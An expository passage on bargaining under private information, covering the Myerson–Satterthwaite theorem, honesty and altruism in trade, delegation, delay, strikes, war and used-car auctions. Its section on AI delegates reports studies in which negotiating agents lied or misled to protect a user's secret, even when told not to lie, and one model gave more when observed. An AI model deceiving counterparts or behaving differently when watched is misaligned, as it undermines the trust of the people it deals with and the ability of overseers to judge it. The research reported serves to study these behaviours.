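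In the main example, a person with *m* dollars has utility *m* without the object and (1 + *θ*)*m* with it, where *θ* is private information between 0 and 1. Money is more useful to whoever has the object, so an efficient outcome never leaves the object with one person and money with the other. The Pareto frontier consists of lotteries in which the winner gets the object and all the money.

Suppose the seller has $100 and the buyer has $300. A lottery gives everything to the seller with probability 1/4 and to the buyer with probability 3/4. A seller with *θ* = 0.5 has a utility of 150 before the lottery and an expected utility of ¼ × 1.5 × 400 = 150 with it. The buyer's utility rises from 300 to an expected 300(1 + *θ*). The outcome is efficient for every pair of types, and neither trader can gain by lying because neither has to report anything.

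For more general preferences, Garratt and Pycia prove that efficient trade is possible if private information has a small enough effect on utility. The result holds for every initial division of money except possibly one. An earlier version of the paper (Garratt and Pycia 2014) divides the proof into three cases. In one, the seller has so much money that not trading is efficient. In another, a single set of terms suits every type. Only the remaining case requires a lottery whose odds depend on the traders' reports. In another version, they add that two parties with realistic levels of risk aversion can trade efficiently even if they know considerably less about each other.

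These results show that the theorem depends on its assumption about money, but they also change what counts as efficient. If both traders value the object almost equally, the efficient outcome may be a lottery, so an observer cannot judge a deal only by whether the object went to the person who would pay more. House buyers who refuse to gamble their savings on such a lottery are rejecting an unfamiliar and frightening procedure, so their refusal is weak evidence that they are uncooperative.

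### Many traders and many decisions

Competition reduces the rents that each trader can demand. Garratt and Pycia credit Makowski and Mezzetti with showing that a seller can trade efficiently with several buyers under some distributions of valuations. Suppose the seller's valuation is uniform between $0 and $100, and each buyer's is uniform between $0 and $150. The broker now charges the winning buyer the higher of the seller's valuation and the second-highest buyer's valuation, and pays the seller the highest buyer's valuation.

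With four buyers, the broker loses $26.71 on average and can charge the seller an entry fee of at most $23.95. With five, the loss falls to $23.28 and the maximum fee rises to $27.19, so the fee can cover the loss and full efficiency becomes possible. The fifth buyer makes the two highest valuations more likely to be close together, which reduces the winner's rent. It also raises the price that even a $100 seller can expect.

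If all buyers and sellers have the same range of valuations, full efficiency remains impossible for any finite number of traders. But McAfee reports that the loss per trader shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of buyers or sellers, whichever is smaller. In a large market, private valuations therefore explain little of any substantial inefficiency. A buyer and seller who fail to agree may also have lost nothing, because each can trade with someone else.

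Adding people does not help achieve efficiency if everyone must agree. The Royal Swedish Academy's survey describes Mailath and Postlewaite's work on public projects that need unanimous consent. As the number of participants grows, the probability of funding the project tends to zero. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows the project could make them all better off.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that two parties can also reduce the loss by linking many decisions. The method limits how often each party may make a given claim. Suppose the traders in Myerson's example bargain over 100 objects with independent valuations. The seller must claim a value of $80 for exactly 50 of them and $0 for the rest, and the traders split the difference on each object.

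The seller can now exaggerate the value of one object only by understating the value of another. If she swaps her claims for an object worth $0 to her and one worth $80, her expected profit on the two against an honest buyer falls from $35 to a loss of $5. She still has to misreport some values if she does not value exactly 50 objects at $80, but this affects only about 4 objects in 100 on average, and about 4 in 1,000 when there are 10,000 objects.

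The traders therefore approach full efficiency as the number of decisions grows, if the decisions are independent and both sides know how often each valuation should occur. One failed order between a company and its regular supplier is weak evidence of anything. But if they lose a large share of the possible gains over hundreds of similar orders, they are probably using a worse procedure than they need to.

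### Proving a valuation

In all the cases so far, traders cannot prove their valuations. If they can, their information rents may disappear. Unproven claims do not have this effect, because a trader with a different valuation could make them too.

Letting people choose whether to prove their private information may be enough to reveal all of it. Suppose a seller is known to have no use for an object, and a buyer's valuation is uniformly distributed between $0 and $100. They agree to trade at half the buyer's valuation if he proves it, and otherwise at half the average valuation of buyers who don't prove theirs.

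If every buyer stayed silent, the price would be $25. Buyers who valued the object below $50 could then get a lower price by proving their valuations. Once they did, the remaining silent buyers would have an average valuation of $75 and would pay $37.50, so buyers between $50 and $75 would also provide proof. This continues until only a $100 buyer has no reason to provide proof. Economists call this unraveling. Every deal then goes ahead, because each buyer pays half of what the object is worth to him.

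Unraveling depends on how the other party uses the proof. If the seller can name any final price, a buyer who proves a valuation of $70 will have to pay almost $70. If he stays silent, he might pay only $50, the price that is best for the seller when she knows nothing about him. Silence is also harder to interpret if some buyers cannot prove their valuations. Some evidence reveals more than the fact being proved, as when a country can prove its military strength only by showing an enemy where to attack.

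When both valuations are private, the order of disclosure also matters. If a buyer who values the good at $70 proves this first, a seller who values it at $0 can conceal her valuation and demand $69. Each trader may therefore refuse to disclose first, even if both would welcome a full exchange of information.

A conditional commitment can solve this problem. In the uniform example, each trader could commit as follows: "If you have made the same commitment, I will prove my valuation and trade at the midpoint whenever trade benefits us both. Otherwise I will prove nothing and not trade." A seller with a $40 valuation expects to gain $9 by making this commitment and gets nothing by refusing. No trader expects to lose, none can lie, and together they obtain the full $16.67 per meeting without outside money.

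DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) develops this idea for computer agents that can inspect each other's commitments. Each agent can make disclosure of its private information depend on how the other has committed to use it. The paper gives sufficient conditions under which this lets the agents reach ex post efficient outcomes without a mediator, and it constructs programs that approximately implement these commitments.

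The commitments must be binding. Otherwise, a partner could stay silent and ignore the trader's threat to walk away, since the trader would usually do better to bargain. A trader who has received proof could also abandon the midpoint and demand more.

The proof must also cover what determines the valuation. A car dealer can show an invoice, and a company can open its accounts to an auditor, but a buyer cannot easily prove how much he would enjoy driving the car. If both sides could have proved their valuations and bound themselves to fair terms, private information alone does not explain why they lost a worthwhile deal.

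## Whether concealing a valuation is uncooperative

Traders who cannot prove their valuations can still state them truthfully, and honest traders who split the difference complete every worthwhile deal. So someone who blames the traders for a lost deal can accept the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem but object that it assumes the traders are uncooperative. They could argue that the theorem describes people who misstate their valuations whenever they benefit from doing so, and that cooperative people would tell the truth.

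### What honesty earns the traders

The uniform example shows how far this objection is true. The traders make sealed offers and split the difference between them. The amounts below are averages over all meetings, including those without a sale.

If both traders are honest, they share the first best of $16.67 equally, so each gains $8.33. In the linear equilibrium, where both shade, each gains $7.03. Mutual honesty would therefore bring each trader $1.30 more than the best equilibrium of any voluntary procedure.

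However, an honest trader is easy to exploit. If a seller with valuation *s* knows the buyer is honest, her best ask is (1 + 2*s*)/3. She then sells with probability 2(1 − *s*)/3 and makes an average profit of (1 − *s*)/2 per sale, so her expected profit is (1 − *s*)²/3. Averaged over all sellers, this is 1/9, or $11.11.

An honest buyer with valuation *b* reaches a deal with this seller only if her valuation is below (3*b* − 1)/2. His gain from a deal is half the difference between his valuation and her ask, so his expected gain is (3*b* − 1)²/24. If his valuation is below $33.33, he never gets the object. Averaged over all buyers, the expected gain is 1/27, or $3.70, which is less than half of what it would be if the seller were honest too.

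A seller may not know whether the buyer is honest. Suppose that a trader who shades always makes the same offers as in the linear equilibrium, except that sellers never ask for less than their valuation and buyers never bid more than theirs. The expected gains are then:

| | Honest buyer | Buyer who shades |
|---|---|---|
| Honest seller | $8.33 each | Seller $5.21, buyer $10.68 |
| Seller who shades | Seller $10.68, buyer $5.21 | $7.03 each |

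This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each trader does better by shading whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither shaded. Self-interested traders therefore both shade, and each ends up with $7.03 instead of $8.33. People usually call the other choice in such a game, here not shading, "cooperating", so the objection looks correct if we consider the game before the traders learn their valuations.

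### The traders who would lose

A buyer who knows his own valuation *v* can compare his expected gain in each case. Under mutual honesty, he buys from every seller whose valuation is below *v* and keeps half the difference, for an expected gain of *v*²/4. In the linear equilibrium, he buys only from sellers whose valuations are at least $25 below his, so his expected gain is (*v* − 1/4)²/2 if *v* is above 1/4 and zero otherwise.

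| Buyer's valuation | Expected gain if both are honest | Expected gain if both shade |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $50 | $6.25 | $3.13 |
| $70 | $12.25 | $10.13 |
| $90 | $20.25 | $21.13 |
| $100 | $25.00 | $28.13 |

The two amounts are equal at about $85.36. Buyers who value the item above that point do better if both sides shade, and so do sellers who value it below about $14.64. In about 27% of meetings, at least one trader would do worse if both were honest instead.

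A buyer who values the object highly shades his bid because an honest bid would raise the price he pays. If he values it at $100, the seller values it at $40, and both are honest, he pays $70. In the linear equilibrium he bids $75, she asks $51.67, and he pays $63.33. By shading, he loses only the trades with sellers who value the object at more than $75, and he would have gained at most $12.50 from any of them.

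Mutual honesty therefore does not benefit every type. A buyer with a $90 valuation would lose 88 cents on average under a pact of honesty. But refusing the pact may also be unwise, because the seller would then learn that his valuation is above $85.

The objector can reply that honest traders do not have to split the difference. Mutual honesty creates an extra $2.60 per meeting, and a suitable schedule of payments could divide this so that every type is $1.30 better off than in the linear equilibrium. High-valuation buyers would pay less than the midpoint, and some payments would be made even without a sale, because a buyer who values the good at $0 never buys but must still gain $1.30.

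This reply succeeds, but it requires more than honesty. The traders would have to agree on the schedule and then report honestly under it, even though some of them could gain by lying. The theorem guarantees that some could, because the schedule is efficient, voluntary and uses no outside money. Whether traders who lie are uncooperative depends on what "uncooperative" means.

### Honesty, spite and better rules

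Defining cooperativeness as honesty makes all shading uncooperative, which is odd because the same deals can fail when everyone tells the truth. By the revelation principle, the linear equilibrium has a counterpart in which both parties report their valuations truthfully, which Myerson and Satterthwaite describe. A mediator completes the sale only if the buyer's reported valuation is at least $25 higher than the seller's, and sets the price by adding $50 to the sum of the two valuations and dividing the total by three. A seller who values the good at $60 and a buyer who values it at $80 fail to trade under either procedure, but an observer who judged them by their honesty would fault them only in the auction.

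Being honest about a valuation is also not enough to make someone cooperative. A seller may truthfully say that the object is worth $40 to her and still refuse to sell for less than $70, in which case she loses any buyer who values it between $40 and $70.

A much weaker definition of cooperativeness is the absence of spite. A spiteful trader would give up some profit to reduce the other's. The traders in the theorem would not do this, so they are not uncooperative under this definition, however much self-interest leads them to shade.

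One can also call traders cooperative if they accept any feasible rule that is better for every type. The traders in the linear equilibrium meet this definition because that equilibrium is already incentive-efficient. The traders in the $90 equilibrium of Myerson's example would fail it if they turned down the available rule that gives every type 62.5 cents more. The definition fits the earlier idea of seeking outcomes that are better for all parties, and a trader can meet it without revealing a valuation.

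The weak point of the definition is the word "feasible". A rule counts as infeasible if traders would lie under it, so traders are excused under the definition for not adopting rules that only their own willingness to lie rules out. Answering this objection requires knowing what would happen if the traders cared about each other.

### Caring about the other side's gains

The most direct definition of cooperativeness is the weight *w* that a trader puts on the other's gains. At *w* = 0 the trader is indifferent to them, and at *w* = 1 the trader values a dollar for the other as much as a dollar for themselves. In *Mechanism Design and Intentions*, Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016) mention Kucuksenel's work on altruists, who have a positive weight, and Tang and Sandholm's work on auctions among spiteful bidders, who have a negative one.

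Suppose both traders in the uniform example put the same weight *w* on each other's gains, and both know it. Altruism doesn't change the extra gain from imitating a trader with a slightly different valuation, so the information rents still total $33.33. But it increases the amount available to cover them, because efficient trade is now worth (1 + *w*) × $16.67 to the two together. This reaches $33.33 only when *w* is 1. With any lower weight, no voluntary rule without outside money is fully efficient in this example.

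Altruism does shrink the loss. In the split-the-difference auction, the following offers are an equilibrium for traders with weight *w*:

- The seller asks 2*s*/3 + 1/(4 + 2*w*).
- The buyer bids 2*b*/3 + 1/3 − 1/(4 + 2*w*).

They trade when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least (1 − *w*)/(4 + 2*w*). When *w* = 0, this is the familiar $25. The result is again the second best, because for such traders the theorem requires an average difference of 1/(2 + *w*) between the valuations of pairs who trade, and these offers produce exactly that average.

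| Weight on the other's gains | Ask of a $40 seller | Smallest gain at which they trade | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/4 (spite) | $55.24 | $35.71 | 70.8% |
| 0 | $51.67 | $25.00 | 84.4% |
| 1/4 | $48.89 | $16.67 | 92.6% |
| 1/2 | $46.67 | $10.00 | 97.2% |
| 3/4 | $44.85 | $4.55 | 99.4% |

Kucuksenel's *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2012) reaches a similar but more general result. It characterizes the interim efficient mechanisms for people who care about each other's well-being and shows that altruists trade private goods more often than selfish people do.

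Shading therefore does not prove indifference. A seller who counts every dollar of the buyer's gain as 50 cents of her own still asks $46.67 for an object worth $40 to her, and still loses deals worth less than $10. The amount of shading is more informative than its presence. Indifferent traders would complete a deal worth $30, while mildly spiteful traders would miss it. But traders who miss such a deal may instead have followed a worse equilibrium, so the missed deal is only weak evidence of spite.

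Strong altruism can lead a seller to trade at a loss. With an altruism weight of 1/2, a seller who values the item at $80 asks $73.33, and a buyer who values it at $100 bids $80. She sells at $76.67 and loses $3.33, which she accepts because the buyer gains $23.33.

When the weight is exactly 1, the two traders have the same goal and the price no longer matters to either. The economic theory of teams studies this situation, in which people share a goal but have different information. Such traders do not need to state their valuations honestly, as long as they use a common code. If both always name two thirds of their valuation, the bid exceeds the ask exactly when trade is worthwhile. But if the buyer names two thirds of his valuation and the seller names all of hers, a buyer with a $60 valuation bids $40, a seller with a $50 valuation asks $50, and they miss a deal that both wanted.

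In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) count failures of this kind as miscoordination, where agents with the same goal still fail to cooperate. One cause they give is limits on how much or how quickly the agents can communicate. They treat bargaining failures separately, because parties to a bargain want different things and have a reason to withhold what they know. They warn that more capable AI systems may not overcome this incentive by default, because it is strategic.

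### Rewarding kindness and imagining the other's role

Some people will give up money to reward good intentions or punish bad ones, and Bierbrauer and Netzer study trade between such people. These traders judge an action partly by what else the person could have done. Bierbrauer and Netzer cite an experiment by Falk and Fischbacher in which people thought it very unfair to offer someone 20% of a cake when the proposer could have offered half, but less unfair when 20% was the only possible offer.

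Suppose a designer gives each trader an extra option to enrich themselves at the other's expense. If neither takes it, each sees the other as kind and is willing to repay the kindness by reporting honestly. Bierbrauer and Netzer prove that if everyone knows how much weight each trader puts on kindness, then under certain conditions any efficient outcome is attainable with voluntary participation, so the impossibility result does not hold for such traders.

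The inefficiency largely returns if either trader might be selfish. A rule whose outcome depends only on the valuations must be incentive compatible for selfish traders too, however rare they are. The designer can do better by letting the outcome also depend on who is selfish. In one bilateral trade example, traders have an option to enrich themselves, which only selfish traders take. As selfish traders become rarer, the probability of an efficient outcome approaches one.

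This partly answers the complaint that the word "feasible" excuses liars. An honest buyer who says the object is worth $45 to him sounds just like a buyer who values it at $70 and is understating. The seller cannot give one of them a better price without giving it to the other, so rules that guard against lies also hurt honest people. How much depends on how common liars are and on whether the rules can separate the two groups.

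Daske and March (2024) instead use the fact that traders also have private information about how much they care for each other. They combine the trading mechanism with a second mechanism that deals with these social preferences and helps to pay for the first.

Rivero Wildemauwe (2023), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, considers people who ask what would happen if the other person acted as they do. Each player chooses a selling price and a highest acceptable buying price before learning which role they will have. With a degree of morality κ, a player maximizes:

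(1 − κ) × (own payoff against the other's actual plan) + κ × (own payoff if the other used the same plan)

In one version, only the buyer's valuation is private, and every possible buyer values the object above its known cost. Self-interested players may settle on a price that excludes some buyers. Any κ between 0 and 1, however small, removes these equilibria, because players who imagine being the buyer will not set a price they would refuse to pay. Altruism removes the same inefficiency only if players care a good deal about the other side.

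But self-interested players in that model also have a fully efficient equilibrium, so morality only leads them to an outcome that was already available. No such equilibrium exists in the uniform example, where both valuations are private, so the finding does not show that a slight moral concern would be enough there.

Laboratory evidence suggests that social preferences of some kind affect trade under private information. *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences* (2014) reports that a non-negligible fraction of subjects did not behave as intended under a mechanism that would be optimal for selfish traders, and that models of social preferences can explain these deviations. A second mechanism, designed to work whatever people's social preferences, did lead subjects to behave as intended, but it was more profitable than the first only if deviations under the first were frequent enough.

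### Wanting to cooperate and being able to

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have what cooperation requires, such as a way to communicate, a reputation to protect or a means of committing themselves. The altruistic traders in the table above want to cooperate but still lose deals because they cannot prove their valuations or commit to honesty. Self-interested traders who can do both can complete every worthwhile deal, as with the conditional commitments described earlier. A lost deal may therefore mean that the traders did not want to cooperate, or that they lacked what cooperation requires.

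The same difficulty arises when agents do cooperate. Perrault and Wilder gave three AI models choices between packages of credits for themselves and for another model. GPT-5.6 Sol chose as if the other model's credits were worth as much as its own when that model was described as its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals, and as if they were worth less otherwise. It gave more away when told that future partners would see its choices, which suggests that it was generous partly for the sake of its reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 treated credits for nearly all other models as equal to its own, and whether future partners would see its choices made little difference.

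The two models might make the same generous choice for different reasons and would then behave differently when nobody was watching. Similarly, a seller who asks only $46.67 for her $40 object may care about the buyer or may hope for repeat business. Perrault and Wilder vary one condition at a time to tell such motives apart. They warn that changes in framing can greatly alter current models' behavior, so the weights they measured may not carry over to other settings.

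### Bargaining on someone else's behalf

The case for disclosure is weaker when the negotiator acts for someone else. A lawyer, a broker or a purchasing manager usually has a duty to keep the client's limit confidential, and an AI agent that negotiates for a user may have instructions to do the same.

If the other side shades, an honest delegate also costs the client $1.82 per meeting and brings the other side an extra $3.65. The two sides together gain more, but at the client's expense. An altruistic delegate might even sell the client's object at a loss, as the $80 seller did. So the weight a delegate puts on the other side's gains is a poor measure of cooperativeness unless the client also cares about those gains.

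*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by treating both too little and too much cooperation as errors. Its scale runs from −3 to +3 and keeps cooperativeness separate from altruism and competitiveness. In an example near the lower end, an AI anesthesiologist refuses to share heart-rate data that a surgeon needs, and the patient dies. In one near the upper end, a company's agent gives trade secrets to another company and bankrupts its own. An agent at zero follows its mandate, cooperating when joint work raises expected value and declining when it does not.

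A client's valuation falls between these examples. Sharing it would help the parties reach a good outcome, as with the heart-rate data, but the other side could use it against the client, as with a trade secret. Measured against the scale's midpoint, a delegate who volunteers the valuation to a counterpart free to exploit it is cooperating too much.

A delegate who keeps a valuation confidential can do so in several ways, which differ morally. Suppose the client is a buyer who values the object at $70:

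- The delegate stays silent by declining to say what the object is worth to the client.
- The delegate shades by bidding $55.
- The delegate lies by claiming that the client cannot pay more than $55.

Silence gives the seller no false information, and neither does the bid if both sides understand the procedure. A bid is an offer to pay, and a seller who knows the equilibrium can work out from a bid of $55 that the valuation is $70. She learns this too late to change her ask, but nobody has deceived her. The claim about what the client can pay is different because it is meant to make her believe something false. The delegate would also be making a false statement if a mediator asked for the client's valuation and he answered $55, even though $55 would be an ordinary offer in the auction.

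A duty of confidentiality therefore permits silence and shading but doesn't require lying. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) tested whether AI delegates stay within this limit, using a simulated company where AI agents divided up work for their users. Two users, Alice and Carol, each had a confidential reason to avoid the same colleague, who had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. The agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons. Alice's and Carol's agents could deceive, disclose the secret, withhold the reason or give in.

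In the main experiment, 135 of 140 agents running on open-weight models tried to keep their user away from the colleague. Of these:

- 41 made false claims, for example about how well the other task suited their user.
- 66 misled without a specific false claim, by presenting some other true consideration as the real reason.
- 28 did not deceive, mostly because they declined to explain.

Stricter instructions on confidentiality protected the secret but did not make the agents more honest. The share of agents that revealed it fell from 71% with no instruction to 29% with an ordinary one and 1% with a strict one, while the share that did not deceive fell from 38% to about 20%. For five of the models, Taraz and colleagues also tested the strict version with an added instruction never to lie on the user's behalf. Out of 100 agents, 30 made false claims with the added instruction, compared with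 28 without it.

These rates come from a single scenario that puts agents under pressure, and Taraz and colleagues do not claim that the rates apply elsewhere. The secret in that scenario was also a reason rather than a price. But the pressure came largely from the demand for an explanation, which a procedure can omit. In a sealed-offer auction, nobody has to explain a low bid, so a delegate can protect the client's valuation without making anything up.

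A delegate can also cooperate in ways that reveal nothing. It can propose a sealed-offer auction instead of open-ended haggling, accept a neutral mediator, or ask its client for permission to exchange valuations if the other side is bound to do the same. The clients then decide whether to disclose, and their answer may depend on whether they already know their valuations.

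## Delay and breakdown in bargaining between people

Bargaining with sealed offers ends after one step, but people usually make an offer, wait for an answer and try again. A refusal then need not end the bargaining, so private information may delay a deal instead of preventing it. A strike that ends in a contract is one such delay, and it is inefficient because the two sides could have signed the same contract on the first day.

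### Waiting as evidence of a weak interest

A trader can prove that a deal is worth little to them by holding out for a better price, because a trader with more to gain loses more by waiting. Merely saying that the deal is worth little doesn't prove it, since anyone can say so. Suppose each week of delay shrinks both traders' gains by 10%, and a buyer could have an object today for $10. A buyer who values it at $100 loses $9 by waiting a week, while one who values it at $20 loses only $1.

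Suppose everyone knows that the seller has no use for the object, but only the buyer knows whether he values it at $20 or $100. She offers him a choice between paying $50 now and paying $10 after a delay. A $100 buyer gains $50 if he pays now. With a delay of five weeks, the $90 he would gain at the lower price shrinks to $53.14, so he would rather wait. With a delay of six weeks, it shrinks to $47.83, so he pays now. Only the $20 buyer then waits, and his deal loses $9.37 of its $20 value to the delay, even though only the $100 buyer had a reason to lie.

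This plan requires the seller to keep her word. Once a buyer has chosen to wait, she knows that he values the object at $20, and both would gain by trading immediately. But if a buyer who values it at $100 expected her to sell early, he would choose to wait too.

### Falling prices and the Coase conjecture

Suppose instead that the seller names a price each week and cannot commit to any later price. She considers the two valuations equally likely. In equilibrium, she lowers her price as follows:

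| Week | Price | Who buys | Share of all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.20 | Three quarters of the $100 buyers | 37.5% |
| 2 | $28.00 | The remaining $100 buyers | 12.5% |
| 3 | $20.00 | The $20 buyers | 50% |

A buyer who values the object at $100 is willing to buy in any of the three weeks. He gains $64.80 by buying in the first week, and gaining $72 in the second or $80 in the third is worth the same to him once he discounts for the delay. If all the $100 buyers bought in the first week, the seller would drop the price to $20 in the second, and each of them would have done better to wait. So some of them must refuse the first price. One in five of the remaining buyers then values the object at $100, which is just enough to make it worthwhile for the seller to ask $28 before she asks $20.

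The seller expects $24.45. Together, the traders expect $56.85 out of a possible $60, and delay costs them the other $3.15. If the seller could commit to a single final price, she would expect almost $50, as in the earlier example.

More frequent offers weaken the seller further. If waiting for the next offer reduces the value of a deal by 1% instead of 10%, she opens at $22.38 and reaches $20 in the fourth round. As the time between offers approaches zero, the opening price falls to $20 and almost every sale takes place immediately. Economists call this the Coase conjecture. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good such as land cannot keep the price high, because buyers expect her to cut it later.

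Later proofs of the conjecture cover cases like this one, where even the least eager buyer is certain to gain from trade. If some buyers may value the object no more than the seller does, the bargaining can also have equilibria with high prices and long delays. But private information is a poor explanation for a long delay when only one side has it, both sides know that a deal is worthwhile, and new offers can be made quickly.

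### Delay when both valuations are private

When both traders' valuations are private, they may not know whether any deal is worthwhile, and the bound from the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The bound also covers delayed trade if waiting shrinks both traders' gains at the same rate. To a risk-neutral trader, a deal that loses a sixth of its value through delay is worth exactly as much as a five-in-six chance of the same deal now, so the theorem's proof still works with "share of the value that remains" in place of "probability of trade".

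In Myerson's example, the second-best rule cancels one in six of the sales that would create a gain of $20. A mediator could instead complete all these sales, but delay them until their gains have shrunk by a sixth, which takes about 18 days if they fall by 1% a day. Every worthwhile trade would take place, but expected gains would still be $33.33 out of a possible $35. This is why the traders Ausubel and Deneckere describe do no better than traders who lose some deals for good, even though they eventually complete every worthwhile trade.

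Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) shows how such delays can arise without a mediator. In his model, two traders with private valuations each choose how long to wait before making an offer. In the equilibrium he constructs, a trader who expects a large gain is more impatient and makes an offer sooner, so the timing of the first serious offer reveals how eager that trader is. The other trader then accepts or, if the offer would leave him too little, waits before making a counteroffer to show that he needs better terms. Trade takes place whenever it benefits both, but only after a delay that reduces their gains.

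In this equilibrium, the pairs with the least to gain from trading wait longest. Neither trader is trying to hurt the other, and a shorter wait would not convince the other side, though their long silence may look hostile to an observer.

### Strikes

Private information can explain why strikes happen. If both sides could foresee how a strike would end, it would seem irrational, since they could agree to the same wage immediately and divide the income the strike would destroy. But a union usually knows less than the employer about how profitable the firm is, and every firm has a reason to claim it cannot afford a raise. Each day without production costs a profitable firm more than an unprofitable one, so a firm that endures a long strike gives the union a reason to believe its claim.

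The union is like the seller who lowers her price each week. It starts with a demand that only a profitable firm would accept, and reduces it as the strike goes on. Kennan and Wilson's *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (1989) compares several models of this kind with strike records. These models commonly predict that longer strikes end in lower wages. The evidence is mixed. McConnell found such a decline in U.S. contracts, while Card found no consistent relation between strike length and wages in Canadian manufacturing.

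By the Coase conjecture, the screening model predicts short strikes if only the firm has private information, because the union can change its demand from one day to the next. Strikes that last for weeks must have some further cause, such as long intervals between serious offers or private information on both sides.

### War

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) applies the argument to states. War destroys lives and resources, so some division of what the states are fighting over would leave both better off than fighting. One reason Fearon gives for rational leaders failing to agree on such a division is that each state has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and an incentive to exaggerate both.

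Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and each would win a war with probability one half. War would reduce the first state's payoff by 10 and the second state's by either 5 or 35, with equal probability. Only the second state knows which. The first state makes a final demand for a share of the territory.

If the first state demands 55, the second concedes whatever its costs, because even with low costs it expects only 45 from fighting. If the first state demands 85, the second concedes only if war would cost it 35. The larger demand gets the first state 85 half the time and a war worth 40 to it the other half, for an average of 62.5. Because this is more than 55, the first state demands 85 and risks a war.

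When the war comes, the first state expects to get 40 from it and the second 45. Both would have done better with a division that gave the first 52 and the second 48. The second state could have said that war would cost it only 5, but it would have said the same if the cost had been 35.

Powell objects in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this argument does not explain long wars well. Battles show each side how strong and determined the other is, so fighting should remove the uncertainty that caused it, yet some wars last for years after that should have happened. Powell emphasizes a different cause, which Fearon also discusses, that states may be unable to commit to a settlement. A declining state may fight a rival it understands fully, because the rival will be able to demand more once it has grown stronger. Private information may thus explain why a war began without explaining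 why it continued.

### Used cars: measuring the unavoidable loss

A researcher has to estimate the parties' valuations to find out how much of an actual loss private information makes unavoidable. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, did this for about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were used-car dealers. About half the cars came from other dealers, and the rest from companies such as banks, manufacturers and rental firms.

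The seller of each car set a secret minimum price, and buyers then bid in an open auction. If the highest bid fell short of the minimum, the highest bidder could bargain with the seller. The auction house telephoned the seller, who could accept the bid, end the negotiation or name a higher price. If she made a counteroffer, the auction house called the buyer, and so on, usually with two to three hours between calls.

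These negotiations were short, so the main loss came from breakdown rather than delay. Of the 133,523 attempts by dealers to sell a car, 75% ended with the seller's first answer, and only one reached a tenth round.

Larsen estimated buyers' valuations from the auctions, because a bidder in this kind of auction does best to stay in until the price reaches what the car is worth to him. Larsen then used sellers' responses to the highest bid to set limits on their valuations. A seller who accepts $6,000 must value the car at no more than that, while one who ends the negotiation instead must value it at $6,000 or more. This method does not require knowing which equilibrium the traders were playing, but it yields a range of estimates instead of a single figure.

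For cars sold by dealers, the results per negotiation are:

| | First best | Second best | Actual bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gains | $2,442–5,045 | $2,397–5,029 | $1,993–3,933 |
| Negotiations that end in a sale | 82–87% | 70–83% | 65% |

The actual bargaining lost 17–23% of the first best. Private information made only $9–59 of this loss unavoidable. The traders fell short of the second best by another $377–1,123, so at most about 14% of the loss was unavoidable. For cars sold by the other companies, the total loss was 12–20% of the first best.

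The unavoidable loss is small because buyers' and sellers' valuations overlap little. Most sellers valued their car at less than almost any buyer did, so trade was worthwhile in more than four out of five negotiations, compared with half of meetings in the uniform example. Larsen points out that the large gap between the first and second best in that example may be weak evidence about real markets.

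Counting deals instead of dollars gives a different result. Out of every 100 negotiations, about 35 failed. In 13 to 18 of these, the seller valued the car more than the buyer did, so nothing was lost. In the other 17 to 23, a worthwhile deal failed. The second-best rule would also have lost between 3 and 13 worthwhile deals, though not necessarily the same ones. Between 16% and 71% of the missed deals may therefore have been unavoidable, but they were mostly deals in which the two valuations were close.

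In at least a third of the failed negotiations, there was no worthwhile deal to make, so it would be wrong to blame the traders for those failures. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem explains less than half of the money lost.

### Why the car dealers fell short

A loss may have innocent causes even if it was avoidable under private information. Larsen suggests three: the traders may have been playing a poor equilibrium, alternating offers may be an inefficient way to bargain in this market, or the second-best rule may be too complicated to use in practice. Alternating offers are easy to understand, whereas the second-best rule would require the auction house to know how both sides' valuations are distributed and the dealers to understand why honesty was in their interest.

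The order of moves may also matter. Under the second-best rule, each trader reports before hearing the other's report. Larsen quotes Ausubel and Deneckere's observation that in ordinary bargaining, the trader who speaks second may be less truthful than one who has not yet heard anything, which can add to the waste. Ausubel and Deneckere also show that when only one side has private information, this extra loss can be avoided for some distributions of valuations.

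If the seller made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, most of the lost gains would be recovered. Expected gains would be $2,344–4,999, almost as much as under the second-best rule. But the buyer's expected gain would fall from at least $822 to at most $649. The second-best rule would also make buyers worse off, with an expected gain of at most $701. Neither change would be better for everyone, so buyers who refused would not be acting out of spite. Because the actual bargaining falls below the frontier, some other rule would make both sides better off on average, but the dealers would have to find it and agree to it.

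Larsen also cautions that all three causes stem from private information. If both sides knew each other's valuations, they would not need a complicated rule and might not get stuck in a poor equilibrium. The $9–59 is the loss that would remain under the best possible rule, so it does not measure the full cost of private information.

The estimates rely on the assumption that, once everyone has accounted for a car's observable condition and general market value, the buyer's and seller's remaining valuations are independent. Larsen defends this by noting that dealers' valuations depend largely on local demand and the cars they already have. The model also does not follow a car after a failed negotiation. A seller may refuse because she expects a better offer next week, and her estimated valuation may include that prospect.

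The mediator also affects whether people reach a deal. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang studied tens of thousands of wholesale used-car negotiations that employees of an outside company mediated by telephone. The best mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the weakest. They did this by helping buyers and sellers agree sooner, not by pushing them to continue when they disagreed. If the mediators dealt with similar traders, some buyers and sellers who failed to agree under one mediator would have agreed under another.

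### Talking before making offers

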